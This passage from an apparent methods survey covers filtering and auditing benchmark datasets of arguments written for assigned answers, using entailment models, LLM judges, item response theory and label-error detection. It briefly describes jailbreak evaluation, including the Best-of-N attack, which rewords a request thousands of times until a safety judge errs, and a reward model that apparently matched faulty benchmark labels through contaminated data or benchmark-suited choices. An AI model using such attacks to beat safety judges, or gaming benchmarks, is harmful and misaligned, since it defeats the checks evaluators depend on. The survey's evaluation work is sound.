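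The next safeguard is a required opening sentence. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to begin its reply with "Sure! I can provide you", followed by the persuasion technique and the answer it was to defend. This probably reduces refusals, because a model that has agreed to a task tends to continue with it. It also repeats the assigned position immediately before the argument. The builder has to remove the sentence afterwards because it is not part of the argument. In "Who Flips?", the opening sentence was part of the argument and stated that the assigned option was correct.

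A text with either kind of opening can still switch sides later, and an opening that declares a side can cause other filters to miss the switch. Builders can avoid this by checking the argument without its opening. Tan and colleagues added their declaration ("The correct answer is actually ...") when they assembled the message for the model under test, and their checking prompt apparently contained only the argument.

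### Entailment models

An entailment model classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. To use it as a filter, the benchmark builder supplies the argument as the first text and a sentence stating the assigned position as the second, and keeps the argument only if the model returns "supports". This removes most refusals, irrelevant texts, balanced surveys, and arguments that plainly defend another option. It works less well on long texts that state the assigned position and then undermine it, because entailment models are usually trained on pairs of short sentences like those in SNLI.

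#### The counter-memory pipeline

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an entailment filter in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a study of knowledge conflicts that is now a historical model for the method. They tested whether a language model's answers would follow a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Earlier researchers had swapped names in existing passages, which left clues to the original answer. For example, one altered sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write the contradicting passages from scratch, and called them counter-memory.

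Each model first answered a question from memory and explained its answer. The researchers then changed the answer. For PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, they substituted another entity of the same type, or the true answer if the model had been wrong. For StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, they reversed the answer. ChatGPT wrote a short passage of evidence for the changed answer and could invent facts as long as the result looked realistic. An entailment model, DeBERTa-V2, checked whether the model's own explanation and ChatGPT's passage supported their respective answers. The researchers also gave each model its own explanation to read and dropped the question if the model then answered differently.

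The appendix gives the number of items left after each step, so readers can calculate how many of ChatGPT's passages the entailment model rejected.

| Model whose memory the passage contradicts | PopQA passages checked | Rejected | StrategyQA passages checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8,920 | 10.9% | 1,627 | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 11,437 | 16.6% | 1,963 | 30.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 7,836 | 32.9% | 542 | 7.7% |
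| Qwen-7B | 9,905 | 27.3% | 799 | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11,733 | 31.6% | 832 | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12,444 | 25.2% | 981 | 16.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7,915 | 47.3% | 662 | 15.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 7,624 | 50.3% | 927 | 16.4% |

ChatGPT wrote the passages for all eight models, so differences in writing ability cannot explain the spread. The questions that reached this step and the answers that the passages had to support varied by model. ChatGPT's reluctance to defend falsehoods is also a poor explanation. Vicuna-33B initially gave wrong answers to 71% of the PopQA questions, so the changed answer was probably true in most cases, yet the filter rejected half of the passages. Many of the rejected passages may have been vague, or the entailment model may have rejected good ones, so these percentages are not noise rates.

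Some passages that passed the filter are still doubtful. One was meant to argue that selfies are more dangerous than the plague. It says that studies have shown this, then compares 259 deaths from selfies with 200 million from the plague. In another, ChatGPT stated that snow is black, then explained why it looks white. Both passages state the assigned position clearly enough to pass an entailment model, but their evidence favours the other side.

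The claim itself can also be faulty. The pipeline was meant to reverse the statement that more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, but it produced "More people today are not related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar". It is unclear what would support that sentence. Builders who generate claims automatically should check them before checking any arguments.

Xie and colleagues found further problems when they read 50 cases in which a model had kept its remembered answer despite seeing only the contrary passage. They attributed 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a commonsense question for which no contrary passage would be acceptable, or a question that gave away its answer, such as which sport EuroBasket 1953 involved. Because the sample included only cases in which the model kept its answer, it can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, but it suggests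 that faulty items inflated the rate at which models kept their remembered answers.

#### What 99% accuracy leaves open

To test the filter, Xie and colleagues labelled 200 random passages by hand as supportive or not supportive. DeBERTa-V2 was 99% accurate, or two errors in 200. Since its rejection rates were high, a random sample of unfiltered passages should have included dozens that were not supportive, so two errors would be a good result for that broad distinction.

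The result provides much less information about opposite-side items, because the researchers counted contradictory and inconclusive passages together. If 2% of passages argued for the opposite side, a sample of 200 would contain about four. A filter that missed half of them and made no other mistake would still be 99% accurate overall. If the opposite-side passages were the only faulty ones, a filter that accepted everything would be 98% accurate.

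A builder needs to know the filter's catch rate, the share of faulty items it rejects, separately for items that argue the opposite side. Estimating a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 such items. If 2% of texts argue the opposite side, the builder would have to read about 3,000 random texts to find that many. It takes less work to pair arguments whose side people have already confirmed with the opposite position, which produces as many known mismatches as the builder wants. These mismatches will be more obvious than natural ones, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Adding texts with long concessions, collected from earlier audits, would make the test more realistic.

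### Judges that know the assigned side

A language-model judge can follow a longer argument than most entailment models, and the builder can tell it exactly what counts as a fault. The builder usually gives the judge the question, the assigned answer and the text, and asks whether the text argues for that answer. The checklist that Boxo and colleagues used is a more detailed version of this prompt.

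Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check arguments that GPT-4o mini had written. They instructed the judge to accept an argument that supported the assigned answer even if that answer might be incorrect. Without this instruction, a judge could reject a good argument for Saturn because Saturn is the wrong answer. Freedman and colleagues scored arguments with a prompt that combined support for the claim with the accuracy and truthfulness of the argument. That makes sense for checking claims, but as a filter for a persuasion test it would remove the arguments for wrong answers that the builder needs.

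The judge in DuET-PD was lenient in another way, because Tan and colleagues told it to reject an argument only if it contradicted the assigned answer or still began with the "Sure!" sentence. A balanced survey or an irrelevant text does neither, so it would probably pass. A stricter prompt would tell the judge to accept only texts that support the assigned answer, and to reject any it finds unclear.

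The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models recognise the safe answer to a question. For each one, GPT-4o mini wrote arguments both for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one. Combining the six persuasion techniques gives these rejection rates:

| Source of the questions | Arguments for the correct answer | Arguments for the wrong answer |
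|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 89 of 23,400 (0.38%) | 58 of 23,400 (0.25%) |
| SALAD-Bench | 8 of 17,019 (0.05%) | 947 of 17,004 (5.57%) |

On SALAD-Bench, the rate differed greatly between the sides, as one would expect from a model trained to avoid harm. It reached 11.8% for arguments that used fear, guilt or anger to promote an unsafe answer. The judge's rejections do not distinguish refusals from arguments for the safe answer, so the number of opposite-side items is unknown.

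The MMLU-Pro figures are more surprising, because arguments for wrong answers failed slightly less often than arguments for right ones. Boxo and colleagues found the opposite in smaller models. One reason may be that GPT-4o mini answered only 43% of the MMLU-Pro test questions correctly, so it often could not have identified which of the two options was false. The judge was also lenient and may have missed off-target items on either side. The failure rates are so low that a judge that wrongly rejected three good arguments in a thousand would produce about as many rejections even if none of the arguments were faulty.

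#### Rewriting until the judge is satisfied

For each of the 1,102 rejected arguments, Tan and colleagues sent the assignment to as many as six other models, with up to two attempts per model, until the judge accepted a result. Fewer than 100 arguments still failed, all of them arguing for unsafe answers in SALAD-Bench, and the researchers edited or wrote those by hand.

Replacing a faulty item keeps the dataset complete, but each new attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a faulty text. Suppose that 30% of new attempts are good, because these are the hardest assignments, and that the judge accepts 95% of good texts and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 285 good texts and 140 faulty ones, so about a third of the replacements are faulty. In DuET-PD this could affect about 330 arguments. That is 0.4% of the total, but most of them would be arguments for unsafe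 answers and would make up about 1.6% of that group. People should therefore check replacements separately from texts that passed the first time.

### Automated blind reader tests

A judge that knows the assigned side may confirm it, just as human reviewers may accept a label they have already seen. An automated blind reader test avoids this by giving a model the same task as the human readers in a blind audit, with "none" as one of the choices. The test detects opposite-side and off-target items and, unlike a yes-or-no judge, tells them apart. Because the model picks the option the text appears to support, the builder can relabel a stance item instead of deleting it.

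As in a human audit, the question must be which option the text supports, not which is right. In the last step of their pipeline, Xie and colleagues asked models to answer from the passage "and your knowledge", which was appropriate for testing how firmly a model held its remembered answer. But a model filtering items with that instruction could answer "Jupiter" after reading a good argument for Saturn. Deleting such items would remove arguments because they failed to persuade, and the remaining ones would produce a higher flip rate.

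Freedman and colleagues used a blind test for a related purpose. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then ranked each set twice, with the arguments presented in random order. The researchers kept only the sets that Claude ranked in the intended order both times. Four arguments can be arranged in 24 ways, so random guessing would pass both rounds about once in 576 attempts. Guesses succeed more often when there are only two sides to choose from, and repeating the test with the options in a different order helps there too.

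A blind reader can still misread a text. An opening sentence that declares one side may mislead it, or it may rely on its own knowledge when the argument is weak. It will also correctly pass a poor argument whose side is clear. Five of the projects described so far combined their safeguards as follows.

| Project | Safeguards in the prompt | Check on the finished text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
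| Xie and colleagues | Permission to invent realistic evidence | Entailment model that receives the assigned answer | 8% to 50% of ChatGPT's passages rejected |
| Tan and colleagues (DuET-PD) | Required "Sure!" sentence | Judge that knows the assigned answer, followed by rewriting and hand edits | 1.4% rejected at first |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Refusal marker, required opening sentence, ban on hedging words | None described | 0.1% to 41.3% refused, depending on the model |
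| Boxo and colleagues | Instruction not to mention the other option | Checklist applied by an evaluator model | Number removed not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | Instruction to write in the first person without announcing a side | Search for refusal phrases, and three people who read 200 arguments | No refusals and no arguments on the wrong side found |

The results in the last column measure different things, so a lower figure does not mean a cleaner dataset. A project with a lenient judge will reject fewer texts than one with a strict entailment model, even if their texts are equally good.

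### What a filter keeps and what it rejects

How clean a filtered dataset is depends on the share of faulty items the filter catches and the share of good items it wrongly rejects. Suppose a builder generates 1,000 arguments, 10% of them faulty, and the filter catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It removes 80 faulty arguments and 45 good ones, so 20 of the remaining 875 (about 2.3%) are faulty.

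| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Kept | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter has reduced the noise rate from 10% to 20/875, or about 2.3%. It has also thrown away 45 good arguments, which make up 36% of everything it rejected. In general, if e is the noise rate before filtering, s the catch rate and r the share of good items wrongly rejected, the noise rate afterwards is

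e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

If only 2% of 1,000 arguments are faulty, the same filter catches 16 of the 20 faulty ones but also rejects 49 good ones, so three-quarters of the arguments it rejects are good. The filter is still useful because it lowers the noise rate from 2% to 0.4%. But its overall accuracy is 94.7%, compared with 98% for accepting everything, so a builder who chose by overall accuracy would use no filter.

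Averages can also hide a difference between the sides. If a judge tends to reject arguments for harmful positions, it will remove more good texts on that side and leave the dataset unbalanced, so the builder should estimate s and r separately for each assigned side.

### Estimating the noise rate from an imperfect judge

The share of items that a judge rejects is not the noise rate, because it includes good items and leaves out faults that the judge missed. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. They use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If p is the share of all items rejected, then p = se + r(1 − e), since the rejected items are the faulty ones that the judge catches and the good ones that it rejects by mistake. Solving for e gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

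e = (p − r) / (s − r).

In the worked example, the judge rejected 12.5% of the arguments, so the estimated noise rate before filtering is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, which matches the true rate. To get the rate among the items kept, the builder puts this estimate into the formula in the previous section.

The correction requires good estimates of s and r, which come from comparing the judge with people on a sample of texts. When faults are rare, a small error in r can greatly change the estimated noise rate. Suppose the 5% came from a sample of 100 good arguments, five of which the judge wrongly rejected. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With the other values unchanged, the estimated noise rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. If p is smaller than r, the formula gives a negative number, which means mistaken rejections alone could account for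 everything the judge rejected.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new texts as on the sample. A judge tested on short, blunt arguments by one model may have a lower catch rate on long arguments by another. Builders should draw the comparison sample from the dataset they want to correct, and draw a new one when they change the writing model or the prompt.

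### Whether models recognise the flaws they wrote

Using one model as both writer and judge is convenient, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives some idea of how well it works. Mancoridis and Hitzig told ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to write texts with particular properties, then asked each model in a separate prompt whether its text had the property. Four of the twelve tests concerned answers with explanations. One of these required a wrong answer with confident but wrong reasoning, which closely resembles writing an argument for a wrong option.

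The paper reports scores corrected for chance, where 0 means guessing and 1 means complete agreement. The averages convert to the following ordinary percentages.

| What the model had to write | How often it later confirmed the property |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer with wrong reasoning | About 90% |
| Right answer with right reasoning | 83% |
| Right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |

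The models usually recognised a wrong answer that they had been told to write, but they did no better than chance at recognising an explanation with a missing step. This suggests that a judge will find an open contradiction more easily than an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 confirmed about 74% of its wrong answers with wrong reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed all of its own. Each model had a small number of tests, and the standard error for Opus 4.5 was about ten percentage points.

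When the judge does not confirm a flaw, it may have overlooked the flaw, or the writer may never have produced it. If a model told to give a wrong answer gave the right one instead, the judge's "no" would be correct. The 10% of texts that were unconfirmed therefore cannot serve as the judge's miss rate, and would overstate it if some were opposite-side items. The researchers excluded refusals, which affected 7.6% of the attempts at tests with explanations. They also excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, so it had shown that it could find the right answer to those that remained.

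Repeating the judgment does not remove the uncertainty. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 tests five times each, and on average 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test. A majority vote over several runs would override the other 8%, but it would not help with a flaw that the model overlooks every time.

Their paper also contains an example of unnecessary rejections. GPT-5 Pro checked 200 outputs for compliance with formatting instructions and flagged 37. The researchers read ten flagged outputs and ten that had passed, and found that all twenty followed the instructions. They had told the checker to reject an output if it was uncertain, which probably explains the false rejections. Because they read only ten flagged outputs, as many as a quarter of the 37 could still have had real faults. But if they had used the checker as a filter without reading its rejections, they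 might have discarded almost a fifth of their data for little or no benefit.

Agreement between writer and judge is not evidence that either is right. In a separate comparison using medical cases, more self-consistent models tended to reproduce more of the errors that physicians had identified. This finding is tentative because the relationship held only between models, not within each one, and there were only ten models. Still, a benchmark builder should choose a judge for its agreement with people rather than with its own earlier output.

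### Judges under attack and shared blind spots

A judge from a different company may still share the same blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels and found that their errors overlapped considerably. The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to attack four open models with prompts designed to get harmful responses. People rated 6,642 of the responses on a five-point scale from harmless to fully compliant. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, many of the judges scored close to 50%. For several attacks, one judge, JailJudge, ranked responses from Llama-3.1-8B barely better than chance, and changing its threshold did not help.

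These results come from an especially difficult set of responses. To save effort, people labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would find easy, so the four judges would have been more accurate on the full set. People considered only 1,437 of the remaining responses harmful, or 22%. Some disagreements may come from the labelling rule, which counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Identifying which side an argument takes is also a different task from judging harm, and probably an easier one.

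The overlap between errors matters more to builders who combine filters. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear match with human ratings either.

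The value of a second filter depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. After the first filter in the worked example, 20 faulty and 855 good arguments remain. If an equally accurate second filter makes independent errors, it leaves 4 faulty arguments and about 812 good ones, for a noise rate of 0.5%. If it misses exactly the same faulty arguments as the first, all 20 remain. If it also rejects 5% of the good ones, the noise rate rises slightly, from 2.3% to 2.4%. A builder can find out which case applies by having people read a sample of the arguments that both filters accepted.

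*A Coin Flip for Safety* also shows that retrying until a judge gives the desired verdict can produce false successes. The Best-of-N attack tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the wording, so even a judge that rarely raises a false alarm may eventually raise one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. Rewriting a rejected argument until it passes has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

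Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers could not estimate how many it missed because people never read the responses StrongREJECT had classified as safe. The Rogan-Gladen correction would need that estimate too, so using it requires people to read some of both the accepted and the rejected items.

### The loss of subtle arguments

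The good arguments that a filter rejects are probably not a random sample. A persuasive writer may concede a point before answering it, quote the opposing view at length, or leave the conclusion until the end. Entailment models and judges can misclassify arguments that do any of these as failing to support the assigned side. A rule that rejects any text mentioning another option also removes rebuttals, and a ban on words such as "however" prevents the model from writing many of these arguments.

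In the worked example, suppose that 180 of the 900 good arguments contain a serious concession and that the filter rejects 20% of these but only 1.25% of the others. It then wrongly rejects 36 arguments with concessions and nine without, for the same total of 45. The share of good arguments that contain a concession falls only from 20% to 17%, so one moderately accurate filter does limited damage. Several filters in a row, or a much stricter one, could remove most of the good arguments with concessions.

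This loss is serious for a deception probe, because the remaining texts may be so blunt that the probe is never tested on the kind of misleading argument people would write. In a persuasion test, it could raise or lower the flip rate, because concessions make some arguments more credible and others weaker. A model may also respond to concessions differently from a human reader.

Reading the rejected items is also the easiest way to find good arguments that the filter has misjudged. In the example, people would have to read 125 texts to recover all 45 good arguments, and could also record whether each of the other 80 was a refusal, a balanced survey or an argument for the opposite side.

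## Finding suspect labels from the answers of many models

Besides having filters and human readers check an item's text, researchers can look for wrong labels by comparing models' answers, which have usually already been collected for scoring. If the models that do best on the rest of a benchmark disagree with an item's label while weaker models agree with it, the label may be wrong. This method can also find answer-key errors, which a check of the text's stance misses.

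### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It starts from a table of which test-takers answered which items correctly, and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item. Here the test-takers are language models. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ gives the recorded answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>).

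The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of giving the recorded answer. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance changes as ability rises. If b = 0 and a = 2, a model with ability θ = 1 gives the recorded answer 88% of the time, and a model with θ = −1 does so 12% of the time. If a is negative, stronger models are less likely to give the recorded answer.

The invented example below sorts 30 models into three groups by their scores on other items and shows how many in each group gave the recorded answer.

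| Item | Weakest ten | Middle ten | Strongest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right key | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard question, right key | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Question with two defensible answers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Question with a wrong key | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The trend in matches across the groups identifies the faulty items. It rises for the sound items, stays flat for the question with two defensible answers and falls for the one with the wrong key. The totals alone are not enough, because the hard question and the one with two defensible answers both have 15 matches.

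A simpler version of the same idea uses only correlations. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly success on each item correlated with success on the others, and flagged the items with the lowest correlations. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of flawed items, 84% of the 50 had a real flaw.

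Some items had flaws other than a wrong label. In one arithmetic question, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost the point. An item from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better. Patterns in the answers can show that an item is flawed, but someone has to read the item to identify the flaw.

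### The 2026 audit

Land and Daniel Bikel applied item response theory to seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a prompt. The other three are the GPQA Diamond science questions and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics collections MATH and GSM8K. They used answers from 114 models from 2023 to 2026, chosen so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

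Wrong labels can distort the estimates of model ability used to find them. The researchers therefore estimated ability only from the 16,300 items on which success correlated positively with success on other items. They then held those estimates fixed and fitted each item separately, including the suspicious ones.

#### The indicator

Their version of the formula has two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>).

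The floor c is the probability that a very weak model gives the recorded answer, for example by guessing. The ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model. For each item, the researchers fitted one curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and another with it fixed at 0. Since they allowed only positive values of a, the first curve can only rise with ability and the second can only fall. The indicator is the difference in fit:

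Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's actual response. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, so the item is suspect.

For the question in the table with the wrong key, a falling curve can match the three success rates of 50%, 30% and 10% exactly, which gives ℓ = −0.543. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at the average of 30%, which gives ℓ = −0.611. The difference is Δℓ = 0.068. Δℓ is about −0.19 for the hard question with the right key and 0 for the ambiguous question.

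#### How well it worked

The indicator was positive for 874 of the 19,164 items that the researchers could fit. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 read the reasons that strong models gave for and against each recorded answer, then classify the label as wrong, correct or subjective. It judged 81% of the flagged items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, excluding subjective ones, it judged 95% mislabelled.

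GPT-5.4 classified about 710 of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, along with roughly 550 (3%) of the more than 18,000 unflagged items. The indicator therefore flagged only a little over half of the items classified this way. It works well for deciding what to read first, but an unflagged item may still be mislabelled or subjective.

These figures also depend on GPT-5.4, a strong model that may share the mistakes of the strong models whose disagreement raises Δℓ. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that many models share. The researchers also read every item with a score above 0.05, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 had sometimes accepted labels they considered subjective. They don't report a precision figure based on their own reading.

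Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label worked almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Panel size mattered more. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes.

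#### Labels that follow an instruction

Some of the audited items were labelled much like arguments written for assigned positions. In one part of RewardBench, the "better" response was written for the actual prompt and the "worse" one for a similar but different prompt. One user asked why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The "better" response was vague, while the "worse" one, probably written for a question about warping, gave specific advice that also solved the user's problem. The labels correctly showed which prompt each response was written for, even though the "worse" response was more useful.

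For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o was told to include subtle errors when it wrote the worse responses. An item entered the benchmark only if two language-model judges agreed on its labels, yet the indicator still flagged 37 of 380 items (10%), compared with fewer than 1% of the GSM8K items. These percentages are not noise rates, and the two tasks differ in other ways, but the RewardBench 2 result suggests that a two-judge filter can leave many doubtful labels in place.

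#### A reward model that agreed with the wrong labels

The panel included six reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong in the benchmarks that compare responses, against 38% for its peers. When most of the labels are wrong, one would expect a competent model to agree with fewer than half of them.

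Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's training data included 40 million comparisons from public collections, which may have contained the benchmark items with their faulty labels. Or its developers may have used training data or selected model versions in ways that suited these benchmarks. The answers cannot show which explanation is correct, and the developers have not released the training data. The model did not stand out in this way on the mathematics and science questions.

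If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, an advantage of 40 percentage points on those items would add two points to the model's overall score. The same check could be useful for deception detectors and stance classifiers, especially when their training data came from the same generator as the test.

### An ensemble that reads the items

Researchers can also have a few capable models label every item and then review the disagreements, which doesn't require estimating ability. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this on four datasets about factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a generated text, and the label records whether the generated text is consistent with the source.

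The researchers sampled 160 items from each dataset. Four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) labelled them with four different prompts each. The ensemble's label was the one with the highest average probability across the 16 combinations of model and prompt. Two of the researchers then independently re-read the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They discussed the cases on which they differed.

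| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages correspond to 84 wrong labels among 182 disagreements, so the original label was right in more than half of the disputed cases. But when the ensemble gave its own answer a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Nobody re-read the items on which the ensemble and the label agreed, so the true error rates could be higher than those in the table.

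Correcting the labels raised the scores of all seven general-purpose language models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. But DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. Its rank by ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a consistent text above an inconsistent one, dropped from second to eighth out of nine. It had probably learned some of the errors in the original labels, and repeating those errors counted as correct on the uncorrected test.

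The procedure may make the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Every correction moved a label towards the ensemble's answer, because the researchers never checked the labels that the ensemble did not flag. Where the ensemble and the original label shared a mistake, models that made the same mistake were still marked correct. Several of the scored models were also in the ensemble, but GPT-4o was not, and its score rose almost as much as GPT-4's.

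#### Confident learning

Confident learning, an older method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang described in 2021, uses a classifier trained on the dataset itself. The researcher trains the classifier on part of the data, has it predict labels for the rest, and repeats this until every item has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Each label's confidence threshold is the classifier's average probability for that label among the items that carry it. An item is suspect when the classifier's probability for a different label exceeds that label's threshold.

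Suppose texts labelled "for" receive, on average, an 80% probability of being "for". A text labelled "against" that receives an 85% probability of being "for" would be suspect. Counting such cases for each pair of labels also estimates how often one label is wrongly used in place of another, which is useful when errors are more common on one side.

The method needs no panel of models, but the classifier learns from the same faulty labels it is supposed to find. It can overcome scattered errors because most examples are labeled correctly. But if a generator regularly misses the "not" in negated claims, the classifier may learn that pattern and fail to flag the errors. Nahum and colleagues' ensemble avoids this problem because its models were not trained on the dataset's labels.

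### Arguments that look mislabelled because they work

How well these methods work on arguments written for assigned positions depends on the models' task. In stance classification, capable models should recognise when an argument supports the side opposite to its intended label, and disagree with that label. Accuracy that falls as models become more capable therefore points to this fault.

In a persuasion test, the same kind of item goes unnoticed. If the builder assigns Saturn but the text argues for Jupiter, nearly every model will keep "Jupiter" as its answer and pass. Item response theory won't flag the faulty item because it looks like a very easy one. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so some opposite-side items would never have entered such an analysis.

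The method may also flag correctly labelled items whose false arguments are persuasive. If a false argument persuades strong models more often than weak ones, success falls as ability rises, just as it does when the key is wrong. The audit found a similar pattern in GPQA Diamond, whose wrong options are designed to be tempting. Six of its 165 fitted items had a positive Δℓ. Weaker models answered these six almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. The researchers assumed that the GPQA keys were right, so some of the six could be real errors, but they acknowledge that the two cases can't be distinguished from the models' answers alone.

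#### Whether able models are easier to persuade

This confusion arises only if some false arguments work better on stronger models, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that larger models can be more susceptible to fabricated evidence. GPT-5's belief scores rose by 119.6% after it read misleading evidence written by GPT-4.1, compared with an average of 93.0% across the tested models. These are relative increases, so a model that starts with little belief in a false claim can show a large increase and still be fairly sceptical. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), other models' appeals to credibility or logic impaired the judgment of more capable models but did no additional harm to Qwen2.5 7B. This may be because a weak model misses the point of a sophisticated argument.

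Other studies found no clear relationship between model size and resistance to persuasion. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), the largest of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B, was the easiest to persuade, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, was among the most resistant. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that Llama 3.2-3B was persuaded almost every time, but that larger models were not always more resistant.

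*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) ranked models by their mathematical ability instead and found that the weaker ones were easier to persuade in almost every pairing. Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar pattern within the Qwen family, where larger models had lower flip rates, but not across families. They also found that the model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates between pairs of models, while the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%. Most of the effective arguments therefore probably work best on models that are easy to persuade in general, and would not look mislabelled. The exceptions are likely to be the subtle or technical arguments that a benchmark builder most wants to keep.

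#### More than one ability

A sound item can also look faulty when a benchmark measures several abilities but the analysis assumes only one. Truong and colleagues show that two valid items can be negatively correlated if they depend on different abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an analysis of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test were negatively correlated. An analysis that assumes a single safety ability could therefore flag sound items because they penalise excessive refusal.

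Persuasion tests have the same problem because they combine knowledge with resistance to pressure. Resistance may also not be a single trait. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models with two kinds of scripted pushback, one that asserted the opposite answer and one that only challenged the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated. A builder who mixes kinds of challenge should analyse them separately. Otherwise, an item may look suspect only because it measures a different kind of resistance from the rest.

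### Asking only which side the text supports

The automated blind reader test can distinguish persuasive arguments from mislabelled ones if the builder runs it on the whole panel of models in a fresh session. A model that was persuaded by a good argument for Saturn should still answer that the text supports Saturn, so the builder can keep the intended label. If the text argues for Jupiter, most models should answer Jupiter.

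Finding an answer-key error requires one more comparison, because in that case the text does support its assigned position. The builder can check what strong models answer before they read any argument. The table applies all three questions to the planet example.

| Item | Strong models' answer before the argument | Side they say the text supports | Their answer after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
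| Persuasive argument for Saturn | Jupiter | Saturn | Often Saturn |
| Opposite-side item (assigned Saturn) | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| Off-target item (assigned Saturn) | Jupiter | Neither | Usually Jupiter |
| Answer-key error (key says Saturn, assigned Jupiter) | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter |

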